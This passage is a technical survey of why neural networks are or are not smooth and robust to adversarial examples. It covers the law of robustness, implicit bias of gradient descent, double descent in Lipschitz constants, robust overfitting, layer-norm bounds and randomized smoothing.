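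This effect is negligible in high dimensions. For n = 60,000 points, n^(1/d) is 1.01 in d = 784 dimensions, 3 in ten dimensions and 245 in two. The theorem also divides these values by a constant of several hundred.

Wu and colleagues conclude that big data can hurt robustness, and they suggest using less data or spreading the points out by adding extra coordinates. Their conclusion holds only for models that fit the noise. If a system computes the extra coordinates from the original input, the same bound still applies to the whole system, because it is still a function of that input and still fits the same noisy labels.

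More and colleagues try to connect these bounds to errors under attack. Among all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, they again obtain a minimum slope of order n^(1/d). When they consider only functions with a limited error under attack, their bound also depends on the attack size ρ. As n grows, it levels off at

(σ − √(σ² − ε))/ρ.

Wu and colleagues' theorem covers every function that fits the noise, including these, so the levelling off reflects a limit of the argument and doesn't show that such functions can stay smooth. The paper is a preprint, its bounds don't involve the number of parameters, and it leaves experiments to future work.

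*The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by a constant lowers the slope without changing any answer, so the paper measures the Lipschitz constant together with the model's confidence. A classifier that fits its training data with far fewer than nd parameters must either have steep scores or make low-confidence predictions.

### When the law does not apply

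Without label noise, no such law can hold for every class of functions. Suppose the target is the first coordinate of the input. A linear model with d parameters fits any number of exact labels with a Lipschitz constant of 1, whereas √(nd/p) would be √n, or about 245 for 60,000 points. Bubeck and Sellke expect some version of the law to hold without noise, but it would have to account for the training process.

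The law also doesn't require a steep function if the model doesn't fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter (2020) as confirmation that early stopping helps. The function can still be steep for other reasons.

The law also concerns only the steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can match all the labels while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, because its steep parts occupy almost none of the space. They also cite a result that the trade-off between smoothness and model size disappears under the Barron norm, another measure of smoothness for two-layer networks.

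A large Lipschitz constant also doesn't imply adversarial examples, as tanh(1000x) showed, so a small model could in principle still be robust. A theorem by Gao and colleagues (2019), which Bubeck and Sellke cite, addresses robustness more directly. If a class of models can fit every labelling of every well-separated set of n points, and keep its answers constant near those points, then its VC dimension (a measure of how many labellings it can produce) is at least of order nd. But this condition is demanding, since a useful classifier only needs to fit the labels that occur.

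### The comparison with image classifiers

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2018), who trained networks of different sizes on MNIST to withstand attacks. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million.

The literal value of nd is 47 million, well above both figures. Bubeck and Sellke argue that the relevant dimension is smaller because images lie near a lower-dimensional surface. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 million to 10 million parameters. The classical rule of one parameter per data point predicts only tens of thousands, so the law comes closer.

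"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" calls this discussion "highly speculative" for several reasons. Nobody knows the effective dimension that the law requires. The noise level is also unclear, and the paper tentatively equates it with the few percent of images that reasonably good models get wrong. The experiments measured accuracy under attack on test images, whereas the law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant. The experiments also limited the change to each pixel, while the law uses Euclidean distance.

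ImageNet has 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each. Bubeck and Sellke assume that its effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than 200,000, in which case their law predicts that a robust model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks for ImageNet had between 100 million and 1 billion at the time, so Bubeck and Sellke raise the possibility that robust models did not yet exist because networks were too small.

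This conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet. With that figure, nd is 560 million, within the range of networks that already existed. They warn that a surface of small diameter behaves as if it had more dimensions, so 40 may be too low. The dimension is too uncertain for the comparison to confirm or refute the law, although they can point to experiments in which larger networks were more robust.

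### Wrong labels and adversarial examples

Fitting a wrong label can create adversarial examples, and we can show this without arguing about steepness. Suppose a training image of a cat is labelled "dog" and the model has learned to call it a dog. If the model correctly classifies a nearly identical cat image, an attacker can change that image into the mislabelled one, and the model will call it a dog.

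How often this happens depends on how densely the mislabelled points cover the inputs. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all belong to one class, but a random 1% of the training points have the wrong label. The nearest-neighbour rule matches every training label. It misclassifies a new input only when the closest training point is mislabelled, so it is wrong on about 1% of new inputs, however large the sample is.

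Suppose an attacker can move each input by up to 0.01. If the interval is divided into 100 cells of that width, the attack succeeds whenever the input's cell contains a mislabelled point. With n training points, the probability that a given cell contains none is about exp(−n/10,000). At least 63% of inputs are therefore vulnerable with 10,000 training points, and more than 99% with 50,000. Accuracy on unaltered inputs stays at 99% throughout, so a normal test would not reveal the problem. More data makes the rule less robust here because it adds mislabelled points. If every label were correct, the rule would have no adversarial examples in this setting.

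A smoother fit does not solve this, because a smoother function that fits a wrong label must be wrong over a larger region. The score is guaranteed to keep the same sign within a radius m/L of a point, where m is the size of the score there and L is its Lipschitz constant. If the score at a mislabelled point is −1 instead of +1, the function is therefore wrong everywhere within 1/L of that point. An attacker who can move an input by ρ can push any input within ρ + 1/L of the mislabelled point into this region.

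On image data, these guaranteed regions are too small to explain much. The distances Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 show that a typical image is about 0.48 from the nearest training image of any kind, so the nearest mislabelled one is usually at least that far away. With the Lipschitz constant of 9.4 that the true labels allow, the region around a wrong label would have a radius of about 0.11, and the usual attack of 0.031 would extend this to about 0.14. Wrong labels could endanger most test images only if training spread their influence much further than the labels themselves require.

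## Smoothness that comes from the training algorithm

A model with enough parameters can fit even random labels smoothly, as Bubeck and Sellke showed with their bump function. The same model can also represent many fits that are not smooth, and training produces just one of all these fits. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from random weights and repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the training loss. The loss usually contains no term for smoothness, yet gradient descent reaches some fits much more readily than others. Researchers call this tendency the implicit bias of training.

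### A direction the data never touch

Take the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and two training points, (1, 0) with label 1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. The derivative of the mean squared error with respect to w₂ is

average over i of 2(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) · xᵢ₂,

where xᵢ₂ is the second coordinate of the i-th training input. That coordinate is always zero, so the derivative is zero too. Gradient descent moves w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ wherever it started.

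The learned function matches the labels exactly whether w₂ starts at 0.1 or at 50. Starting at 0.1 gives a Lipschitz constant of about 1.005, and flipping the sign of the score at (1, 0) takes an input change of length 0.995. Starting at 50 gives a constant of about 50, and a change of length 0.02 is enough.

Weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, removes the difference. With a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) and step size η, each step multiplies w₂ by 1 − ηλ, regardless of the data. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, a starting value of 50 falls to about 0.002 after 10,000 steps. The penalty also causes a small error in w₁, which settles at 0.995 instead of 1.

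In any linear model, each gradient step is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Training on a thousand photographs with 3,072 coordinates each therefore leaves the weights unchanged along at least 2,072 independent directions. If all weights start at zero, they stay at zero along these directions, and training on squared error converges to the exact fit with the shortest weight vector. The Lipschitz constant of a linear function is the length of its weight vector, so this is also the smoothest exact linear fit. This implicit bias toward smoothness depends on the starting point, because training would not remove any nonzero initial weights along the unchanged directions.

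The first layer of a neural network behaves the same way, because the gradient for each neuron's incoming weights is also a weighted sum of training inputs. If some pixels are black in every training image, the weights from those pixels never change. Networks usually cannot start with all weights at zero, because identical neurons would receive identical updates, so they start with random weights. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, calculated how steep such untrained networks are. For a standard random initialization and one hidden layer, the Lipschitz constant is of order √d in Euclidean distance. In wide networks without bias terms, this constant grows only like the square root of the logarithm of the depth. If distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the constant is of order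 d.

Suppose a wide two-layer network starts this way and 1,000 pixels are always black in the training data. The initial slope with respect to each of these pixels is about 1, with a random sign, so their combined slope is about √1,000, or 32. If training barely changes the outgoing weights, this slope remains. An attacker can then cancel a score of 1 by changing each black pixel by about 0.001. Starting both layers with weights a tenth as large would make the initial slope a hundred times smaller.

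### Small weights and straight segments

In a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, small weights produce a simple shape. Each neuron contributes v · max(0, wx + b), which has a single kink where the slope jumps by |v||w|. In *Does SGD Implicitly Optimize for Smoothness?*, Volhejn and Lampert call the sum of |v||w| over all neurons the weights product. They note that with one input, if no two kinks coincide, it equals the total variation of the slope, which is the total amount the slope rises and falls along the line.

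Weight decay penalizes v² + w² instead of |v||w|, but minimizing either penalty gives the same fit if the biases b are not penalized. We can multiply a neuron's w and b by any positive number and divide v by it without changing the neuron's output or |v||w|. Among these rescaled versions, v² + w² is smallest when |v| = |w|, where it equals 2|v||w|.

For the three points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 0), that fit is the tent. Every differentiable fit has slope 1 somewhere between the first two points and slope −1/2 somewhere between the last two, so its slope must vary by at least 1.5 in total, and the same bound holds for fits with kinks. The network

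1 − max(0, 1 − x) − ½ · max(0, x − 1)

is the tent, and its weights product is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. No other function does as well between 0 and 3. By contrast, the fit with a bump of height 1,000 at x = 2 would need a weights product of at least about 17,000.

Training can have a similar effect without weight decay if the weights start small. Volhejn and Lampert cite a result by Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) that, under certain conditions, gradient descent on such networks produces a function close to the one that connects the data points with straight segments.

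The same kind of network, trained on the same data, can give a smooth spline instead of the tent if training adjusts only some of the weights. Suppose the kinks stay fixed at many evenly spaced positions and only the outgoing weights change, starting from zero. The model is then linear in its trainable weights, so gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared outgoing weights. These weights are the jumps in slope, so with enough kinks their sum of squares is proportional to the integral of f″². If the model also has a straight-line term that is left out of this sum, the result is the natural cubic spline, a classical smooth curve for joining points. On the three points, its steepest slope is 1.25 and it peaks at about 1.09, just right of x = 1.

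### Low frequencies first

Training also fits smooth functions faster than rough ones. If the inputs and the fixed kinks are spaced evenly around a circle, we can write the error as a sum of waves, where wave k has k cycles per turn. A function with one kink contains wave k with an amplitude proportional to 1/k². This factor enters twice, once when the error changes an outgoing weight and once when the weight changes the output. The error in wave k therefore shrinks like exp(−ct/k⁴), where t is the training time and c is a constant. A wave with ten cycles takes 10,000 times as long to learn as a wave with one.

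If training also moves the kinks, the network learns high frequencies somewhat faster relative to low ones. Shifting a kink changes the output by a step, which contains wave k with an amplitude proportional to 1/k, so wave 10 takes only about 100 times as long to learn as wave 1. Researchers call this preference for low frequencies spectral bias. The calculation applies to wide two-layer networks whose neurons hardly change during training, and it doesn't necessarily apply to deep networks.

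Spectral bias also affects how training fills the gaps between points. At ten evenly spaced points on the circle, cos(x) and cos(9x) take the same values, so either fits labels that follow cos(x). With fixed kinks, training from zero fits the labels with a mix of the two, in which a wave with k cycles has an amplitude proportional to 1/k⁴. The cos(9x) part has only 1/6,561 of the amplitude of the cos(x) part, so the learned function is almost exactly cos(x).

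But if the initial function contains 100 · (cos(x) − cos(9x)), training never removes this term, because it is zero at all ten points. This is the same problem as with w₂. Spectral bias limits what training adds to the function, but does not remove roughness that was there from the start.

A wrong label among many correct ones changes the target at a single point, and fitting that change takes high frequencies. In this model, training therefore fits the broad pattern before the noise, which helps explain why stopping early can prevent a steep fit.

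### Whether gradient descent minimizes smoothness

Volhejn and Lampert tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, minimizes any particular measure of roughness. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 256 hidden neurons to distinguish the digits in 45 pairs of MNIST digits, using 5,000 images of each digit and target values of −1 and 1. They trained each network until the squared error fell to 0.00001.

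The paper uses four measures. The gradient norm is the average slope at test images. The function path length is the average total rise and fall of the output along a straight line between two test images. The gradient path length is the same quantity for the gradient, so it measures bending. The fourth measure is the weights product.

If training minimized one of these measures, adding training data could never lower it, because a larger set of points is harder to fit. Volhejn and Lampert therefore trained networks on samples of increasing size, from 64 to 8,192 images, and checked whether each measure rose. They reported the rank correlation between sample size and the measure, which is 1 if the measure rises every time. In a second test, they added a penalty on the measure to the training loss. If the penalty produced a much smoother network that fitted the data equally well, ordinary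 training could not have been minimizing that measure.

| Measure | Rank correlation with sample size | Ordinary training | Training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| Function path length | 0.07 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| Gradient path length | 1.0 | 2.62 | 2.35 |
| Weights product | 1.0 | 12.84 | 11.57 |

The function path length cannot fall below 1 in this task, so the penalty removed most of the avoidable length. Volhejn and Lampert conclude that SGD does not minimize either of the measures based on slope. They consider it plausible that SGD favours low values of the two measures based on bending, which the penalty reduced by only about 10%.

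The negative result is more convincing than the positive one. Networks with less than a third of the average slope exist and fit the images just as well, so SGD did not minimize that measure. As Volhejn and Lampert acknowledge, the small effect of the penalty on bending could mean that SGD was already near the minimum or that the penalized training also failed to find it. The networks started from very small weights, so the perfect rank correlations may instead reflect that larger samples required the weights to grow more.

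The weights product is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, although none of the four measures is the constant itself. Each neuron adds at most |v|‖w‖ to the slope, so a network with a weights product of 12.84 cannot have a slope above 12.84 anywhere. If an image has a score of 1, the score therefore cannot reach zero within a radius of about 0.078, in input units.

### Steepness around the interpolation threshold

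As a network gets wider, it reaches the interpolation threshold, the size at which it can just fit all the training labels. Test error often peaks there and then falls again as the network grows, a pattern called double descent. The steepness of the learned function follows a similar curve.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the largest slope at any training input, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. They trained convolutional networks of different widths on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images without any penalty on steepness, and obtained these values for one random starting point:

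| Width (channels) | Largest slope at a training image |
|---|---|
| 5 | 148 |
| 7 | 634 |
| 10 | 756 |
| 20 | 172 |
| 30 | 124 |
| 40 | 106 |

The number of parameters equals the number of images at a width between 11 and 12, close to the peak. From width 10 to width 40, the number of parameters grows about 16-fold, so a bound of the form √(nd/p) would fall by a factor of 4, while the measured slope fell by a factor of 7. This larger drop is consistent with the law of robustness, which gives only a minimum and also assumes label noise.

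Khromov and Singh then shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels. At every noise level, the slope rose and then fell as networks got wider, and the widest networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones. At a fixed width, shuffling more labels made the network steeper until it could no longer fit the noise. Its slope then decreased, which makes sense because the best prediction for pure noise is a constant.

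In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks of 64 different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, for 4,000 passes through the data and without weight decay or other explicit regularization. They measured how fast the loss changes with the input, at each training image and along paths that gradually remove fine detail from it. The average slope of the loss peaked near the interpolation threshold, more sharply around wrongly labeled images than around correctly labeled ones. In much wider networks, the loss was almost flat around both.

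Gamba and colleagues found that wide networks confidently predict the wrong label throughout a neighbourhood of a mislabelled image, rather than fitting the label with a narrow spike and remaining correct everywhere else. Training therefore spreads the influence of wrong labels beyond the images that carry them. However, the measurements follow paths that start at a training image, so they can't establish whether this influence reaches typical test images.

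They also corrupted 80% of the labels in 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Wide networks were smooth around all training images, but their test error showed the second descent only for the classes with uncorrupted labels. When every label was wrong, the networks still became smoother with width while their accuracy stayed near chance. Smoothness around the training data therefore doesn't depend on the labels being correct.

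A flat loss is weaker evidence of smoothness than a flat score. With two classes and score s for the correct one, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), and its slope is the slope of the score divided by 1 + e^s. At s = 10, a score with slope 100 gives a loss with slope of about 0.005, so a very confident network can have a flat loss even if its scores are steep. Khromov and Singh avoided this problem by measuring the scores directly, and they found the same peak.

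Both studies also sample too few places to find the worst case. Gamba and colleagues say their random paths are unlikely to hit adversarial directions. Khromov and Singh added a million mixtures of data points in one experiment and adversarial examples in another, and found only slightly larger slopes. In a two-dimensional example, the largest slope was 136 at the training points and 144 in a search over a million points, while the product of the layers' constants, which is an upper bound, was 389. For ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound, so the true constant could lie anywhere in a very wide range.

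### Steepness during training

Training makes networks much steeper. Khromov and Singh trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a small benchmark with 4,000 training inputs of 40 numbers each. The largest slope grew by a factor of 63 in a network with 256 hidden neurons and by a factor of 40 in one with 65,536. They found similar growth in ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

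Part of this growth is only a change of scale. Once a network classifies every training point correctly, it can reduce the logistic loss further by scaling up all its scores, and the loss reaches zero only in the limit of infinite scores. As Béthune and colleagues pointed out, such rescaling doesn't make a network easier to fool, so a growing Lipschitz constant matters only if it grows faster than the margins.

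Squared error keeps the scores near fixed targets, but Khromov and Singh still found that the Lipschitz constant grew considerably during training and showed the same peak as network width varied, so the scale of the scores isn't the whole explanation. Luo models the growth theoretically, treating the constant during training as a random process driven by gradient noise.

### Training that misses a robust network

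*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that, in some settings, training returns a fragile network even though a robust one exists. The result holds for two-layer ReLU networks with any number of hidden neurons. The training points lie on a sphere of radius √d and are nearly orthogonal to each other, as random points in high dimensions are.

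Their simplest example has d training points, each with a single nonzero coordinate equal to √d. Half have the label 1 and half have −1. A robust network assigns one neuron to each point:

f(x) = sum over j of yⱼ · max(0, 2xⱼ·x/d − 1),

where xⱼ·x is the inner product of the j-th training input with x. At a training point, only that point's own neuron is active, and the bias of −1 keeps all the others well below their kinks. Changing the sign of the output takes a perturbation of at least √d/2, which is about 28 for d = 3,072.

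Now remove the biases and halve the incoming weights:

g(x) = sum over j of yⱼ · max(0, xⱼ·x/d).

This network also outputs exactly 1 or −1 at each training point, and it has smaller weights. But every training point lies at the kinks of all the other neurons. An attacker can move a point with label 1 slightly towards all the points with label −1 at once. The d/2 neurons for those points each add −4/d to the output, together lowering it from 1 to −1. The perturbation has length 2√2, or about 2.8, however large d is.

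Which network is smoother depends on the measure. For d = 3,072, the weights product is about 111 for f and 55 for g, so g is smoother by the measure that seemed to fit SGD best. But near a training point, f has a slope of only 2/√d, or 0.036, while g's slope in the attack direction averages 0.71, about twenty times as much. Small weights gave the tent, which has the lowest possible Lipschitz constant, when there was only one input, but with many inputs they can favour a function that combines many weak contributions, which an attacker can change all together.

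The general proof relies on earlier results by Lyu and Li (2019) and by Ji and Telgarsky (2020). They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, using the logistic or exponential loss. Once the loss is low enough that every training point has the correct sign, the weights grow forever, but their direction approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for the problem

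minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i,

where θ contains all weights and biases. Vardi and colleagues show that every network satisfying these conditions is fragile if the sample is small enough. They add up all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and scale the sum. Subtracting this vector from any training input with label 1, or adding it to any with label −1, flips the sign of the output. To prove this for an input with label 1, they show that the output there is exactly 1, that the positive neurons contribute no more after the move, and that the negative neurons lower the output by at least 2.

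For m points with both labels well represented, the perturbation has length of order √(d/m). With about d almost orthogonal points, that length is constant, compared with √d for the robust network. The same perturbation works for every training point and for every network that training could reach from that sample, whatever its width or initial weights. This is one explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks, as Szegedy and colleagues had observed. However, they also saw transfer between networks trained on different images.

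The theorem applies only to small samples. For random points, m can be of order √d/log d, which is about 7 for d = 3,072, ignoring constants. An extension covers larger samples if only a few points have the smallest margin. The theorem is also limited to training points, two-layer networks and the limit of infinitely long training.

Experiments suggest that the effect extends further. Vardi and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on randomly labeled random points, in dimensions d from 100 to 1,000 and with up to d^1.5 points (about 31,600 when d is 1,000). At least 92% of the points had margins within 10% of the smallest, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the network's classification of all of those points. For the largest samples, though, the robust network they construct would need more neurons than the trained networks had.

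Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons, with as many training points as dimensions, made almost no difference. This is consistent with the measurements of double descent, because even the narrowest of these networks had about a hundred parameters per training point, far past the interpolation threshold. Extra width can remove the peak in steepness without causing training to produce the most robust fit.

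### How much of the smoothness comes from the data

We can change the steepness of a trained network without changing the data. Khromov and Singh trained the same network on MNIST1D with SGD and with Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight. Adam produced a much steeper function, even when they compared the networks at the end of their respective training runs, and its weights had also moved much farther from their starting values. The largest slope also increased with depth, growing roughly as the square of the number of layers, or about sixfold between two and five hidden layers. Volhejn and Lampert started with weights a tenth of the usual size because smaller starting weights led to smoother functions.

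The data affect the learned function, but don't always make it smoother. When Khromov and Singh increased the MNIST1D sample size n from 100 to 4,000, the largest slope grew roughly as n^0.37, or about fourfold. As we saw, adding points can only raise the steepest slope in the sample.

Implicit bias therefore supports the claim that training can pick a smooth fit, but not that the data exclude rough ones, because the preference for smoothness comes from the algorithm, the architecture and the starting weights. A guarantee of smoothness would have to specify all three as well as the sample.

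More data can sometimes make a good starting point unnecessary. If we add the training point (0, 1) with label 0 to the linear example, gradient descent moves w₂ to 0 from any starting value. But this works only because the model is linear. If we add the term w₃ · x₂(1 − x₂) to the model, which is zero at all three training points, gradient descent leaves w₃ at its starting value, and the function can again be as steep as we like between x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

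## Smoothness imposed by penalties and architectures

Ordinary training can leave a network steep, so engineers often add a preference for smoothness. Some methods penalize steepness at or near the training inputs, while others limit how steep the network can be anywhere.

| Method | What it limits | Where the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Slope | At the inputs where training applies the penalty |
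| Adversarial training | Loss under small perturbations | Close to the training inputs, if training finds the worst perturbation |
| Limits on layer norms | Slope | Everywhere |
| Randomized smoothing | Slope of an averaged vote | Everywhere |

### Penalties at the training points

A gradient penalty adds a term for steepness to the training loss. Rosca and colleagues give a general form:

training loss + λ · average of (‖∇f(x)‖² − K²)²,

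where λ sets the strength of the penalty and K is the desired slope. The average runs over the training inputs or points around them. For classifiers, Hein and Andriushchenko instead penalize differences between the gradients of the class scores, since only differences between scores decide the class.

They tested their penalty on MNIST with a Gaussian kernel machine. Attacks needed an average change of 3.12, compared with 1.91 under the standard penalty, and the test error was almost the same (1.44% against 1.48%). But the average radius they could guarantee fell from 0.058 to 0.045. They consider their bound for kernel machines loose, so the true average distance to the nearest adversarial example could be between 0.045 and 3.12.

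A very rough function can have a penalty of zero, because a bump between the training inputs changes neither the loss nor the slopes at those inputs. The penalty can even make a function steeper. A straight line between the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) has slope 1 throughout. With K = 0, the penalty favours a slope of zero at both points, so a function that fits them must be steeper than 1 somewhere in between. The cubic 3x² − 2x³ has zero penalty and reaches slope 1.5 halfway. A function that stays flat except for a climb over an interval of width 0.001 between the points also has zero penalty, but its slope reaches at least 1,000.

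Applying the penalty at more points narrows the gaps between points but does not close them. In more than two dimensions, even penalizing the exact average of the squared slope over the whole input space would not exclude narrow bumps. In d dimensions, a cone of height 1 and radius w has slope 1/w and a base with volume proportional to w^d, so it adds an amount proportional to w^(d−2) to the average. For d > 2, this amount shrinks to zero as the cone gets narrower.

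Adversarial training covers a small neighbourhood of each training input. It chooses the weights θ to solve

minimize over θ the sum over i of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ],

where ℓ is the loss and ε the largest perturbation allowed. The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so training usually approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack starts from a random δ, repeatedly changes it to raise the loss, and brings it back within the limit after each step. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 per pixel, with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031.

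If PGD always found the true maximum, a low enough loss would guarantee correct answers throughout a small cube around each training image. In practice, PGD can miss a narrow region inside the cube where the network answers incorrectly. The objective guarantees nothing outside the cubes, and judging by the distances Yang and colleagues measured, a typical new CIFAR-10 image lies far outside them.

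### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that continued adversarial training can make a network less robust on new images. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, reducing the learning rate tenfold after 100 passes and again after 150. The error on test images under attack rose from 43.2% shortly after the first reduction to 51.4% at the end of training, while the error on training images under attack kept falling. The ordinary test error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so testing without attacks would not have revealed the problem.

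| Data set | Largest change per pixel | Lowest test error under attack | Test error under attack at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

For ImageNet, they continued training a published robust network, and its final error fluctuated widely.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that a wide residual network fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly.

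These results are good evidence that a method can achieve its goal at the training points and fail on other real images. However, they measure accuracy under attack, which is only indirectly related to slope. Overfitting late in training explains only part of the failure, because even the best CIFAR-10 network misclassified 43% of the attacked test images.

Rice and colleagues found that stopping early was the most reliable remedy. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 held-out images to decide when to stop gave an error under attack of 46.9%. Training to the end gave 48.8% when random patches of the images were hidden and 49.1% when the network trained on blends of images. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, did much better, at 40.2%. Doubling the width of the large network lowered its best error to 41.8% and its final error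 to 48.8%, leaving a gap of seven points.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. When Rice and colleagues selected the best checkpoint from plain adversarial training, its error was 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% that the TRADES paper reported under the same attack.

According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is much milder when perturbations are limited to 2/255 than when larger ones are allowed. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) finds that the gap between training and test accuracy under attack grows throughout training on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, even during the first 100 passes through the data, when test accuracy is still improving.

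Researchers have proposed several explanations for robust overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes it to memorization, in which a network suddenly becomes very confident about particular training patterns, and reports that discouraging memorization reduces overfitting. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) attributes it to statistical error, the difference between the sample and the distribution it came from. Other researchers point to wrong labels. These causes can operate together, since memorizing a wrong label is one way of fitting the sample too closely. No proposed remedy has eliminated the problem, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls it a "central failure mode" that early stopping and weight averaging only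 partly relieve.

### Multiplying the layers' bounds

Limiting a network's weights can bound its slope everywhere, because the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Under Euclidean distance, a linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1.

Take the two-layer network

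f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 3x₁) + 2 · max(0, x₂).

The first layer multiplies the inputs x₁ and x₂ by 3 and 1, so its norm is 3. The second layer has weights 1 and 2, so its norm is √5, and the product of the two norms is about 6.7. The true Lipschitz constant is √13, or about 3.6, because the steepest gradient is (3, 2). The product is too large because the first layer stretches x₁ the most, but the second layer gives more weight to the neuron that receives x₂.

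We can write the same function as 3 · max(0, x₁) + 2 · max(0, x₂). The layers then have norms 1 and √13, and the bound is exact. But if the first layer computes 3,000x₁ and the second multiplies the result by 0.001, the bound rises to about 6,000, although the function is the same.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that every ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large bounds. Their search for a good rescaling of a three-layer MNIST network lowered its bound from 26.8 to 21.9 in 31 seconds. A more elaborate method based on semidefinite programming gave 17.9 but took almost five minutes.

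Rescaling cannot fix every loose bound. In another example from Kuang and colleagues, a network computes y = max(0, 1000x) and then z = max(0, −1000y). The product of the layers' bounds is a million, but z is always zero. In deep networks, such overestimates multiply from layer to layer. Kuang and colleagues cite cases where the bound was too large by factors of 100 to more than 10^20.

A loose bound is still valid, so a network cannot have a steep bump anywhere if the product of its weight matrices' spectral norms is small, whatever its training data. Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm to keep this product at or below 1. Other designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve vector lengths. In a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, a bump of height 1 must extend at least 1 unit on either side of its peak. The network cannot match labels that require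 a steeper function.

Limiting the product of the layer norms can exclude more functions than limiting the true Lipschitz constant. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but a two-layer ReLU network has to build it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Both layers then have norm √2, and no rescaling gets the product below 2. With the product limited to 1, the largest multiple of |x| such a network can represent is |x|/2. Some newer designs therefore replace ReLU. The 1-Lipschitz networks in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) use an activation function based on the absolute value.

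Kuang and colleagues argue that penalizing the product during training makes it a tight bound, because a network with more parameters than it needs can often lower the product without changing its function. They prove this for the simplified case of a deep linear network that computes the identity. On MNIST, their networks with sine and cosine activations reached a lower training loss than every other method tested at seven of ten limits. But every method's test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79%, so the lower loss had little effect on accuracy.

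### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing makes many noisy copies of an input x, classifies each with an ordinary base classifier, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input x and counts a base classifier's prediction on each copy as a vote. The expected share of votes for a class varies smoothly with x for any base classifier. Moving x by a distance t shifts the noise distribution by t, which changes the probability of landing in any region by at most t/(σ√(2π)). The expected vote share therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.4/σ. With one input coordinate and σ = 0.25, a spike of width 0.001 in the base classifier changes the expected vote share by at most about 0.0016.

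Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019) found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can guarantee. If the winning class has probability at least p_A and every other class has probability at most p_B, the answer cannot change within the Euclidean radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the worst case, the base classifier has a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards it. After a move of length t, the winning share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ), which falls to one half exactly when t = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16.

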